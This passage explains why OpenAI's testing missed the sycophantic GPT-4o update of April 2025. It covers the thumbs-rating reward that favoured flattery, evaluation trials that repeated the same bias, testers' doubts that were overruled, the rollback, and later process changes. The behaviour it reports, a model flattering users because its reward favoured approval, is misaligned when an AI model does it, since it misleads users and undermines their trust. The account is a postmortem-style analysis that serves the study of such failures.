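OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains why several held-out measurements did not prevent the release of the sycophantic GPT-4o update in April 2025.

Besides adding the reward based on users' thumbs ratings, OpenAI had changed how the model used memory and recent data. Each change had looked beneficial when tested separately, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

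The combined model then went through its own review. Automated tests covered mathematics, coding, chat and personality, and safety tests concentrated on malicious users. Experienced staff tried the model, and a trial with a small number of users tracked thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage. Thumbs ratings had also just been added to the training reward, so the trial partly repeated the same signal. If users give flattering answers a thumbs-up, both the reward and the trial favour a flattering model. A larger trial would have reduced random error but not this bias.

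The staff who tried the model came closest to catching the problem. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time but had not asked its testers to look for it. Some of them still felt that something was off. OpenAI weighed their impressions against favourable results from automated tests and user trials, and chose to release the model. It later called this "the wrong call". The software developer Simon Willison (2025) thinks OpenAI's biggest mistake in the episode was overruling its testers on the basis of those results.

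OpenAI completed the release on Friday 25 April and by Sunday could see that the model was not behaving as intended. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the earlier version on Monday, which took about a day. According to OpenAI's first post on the incident, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

OpenAI responded by adding tests for sycophancy and planning an optional pre-release trial in which users can give direct feedback. It also committed to blocking releases over behaviour problems, even when the only evidence is qualitative and the user trials look good. Someone at OpenAI still has to judge how serious a tester's vague doubt must be to stop a release.
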